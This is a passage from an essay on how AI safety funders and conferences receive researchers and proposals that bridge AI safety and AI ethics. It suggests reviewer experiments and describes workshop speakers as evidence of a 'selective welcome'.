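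These examples show that some funders do pay for bridging work, but a proposal that openly combines both agendas may still have a worse chance than an equally good one that sticks to either. Fellowships also go to people with strong records, so a doctoral student with an unusual idea can take little encouragement from them.

Funders could test the weaker version by sending reviewers two descriptions of the same project, one presenting it only as interpretability research and the other also explaining its purpose for racial justice. If safety reviewers scored the second description lower, combining the two aims would be hurting the applicant's chances of funding. Funders could also publish anonymised figures on rejected proposals. Data from the Australian Research Council made such figures possible for interdisciplinary research in general.

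### A welcome for people more than for proposals

The speaker list of one safety meeting suggests how bridging researchers gain acceptance. At the *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025), which the safety non-profit FAR.AI organised, Kasirzadeh spoke about the hidden pitfalls of AI agents that do science, and Casper spoke about powerful models whose weights anyone can download. Divya Siddarth, whose Collective Intelligence Project had worked with Anthropic on the experiment in public rule-writing, spoke about AI and democracy.

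Judging by these titles, none of the speakers asked the audience to merge with AI ethics or to rank present harm above catastrophe. They brought expertise that safety researchers could use, and their work on AI ethics evidently didn't disqualify them. Proposals to unite the two communities have been received less warmly. Several researchers made such proposals between 2018 and 2021, and two years later people were still making the same case from the beginning.

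"Selective welcome" therefore describes the public evidence better than hostility or neglect. The welcome seems to go mostly to established people and to topics that one community already values, such as interpretability or the choice of whose preferences to train on. But a programme lists only the people who were accepted. The best evidence of hostility would be reviews of rejected papers, unsuccessful grant applications and invitations that were never sent, which are almost always private.
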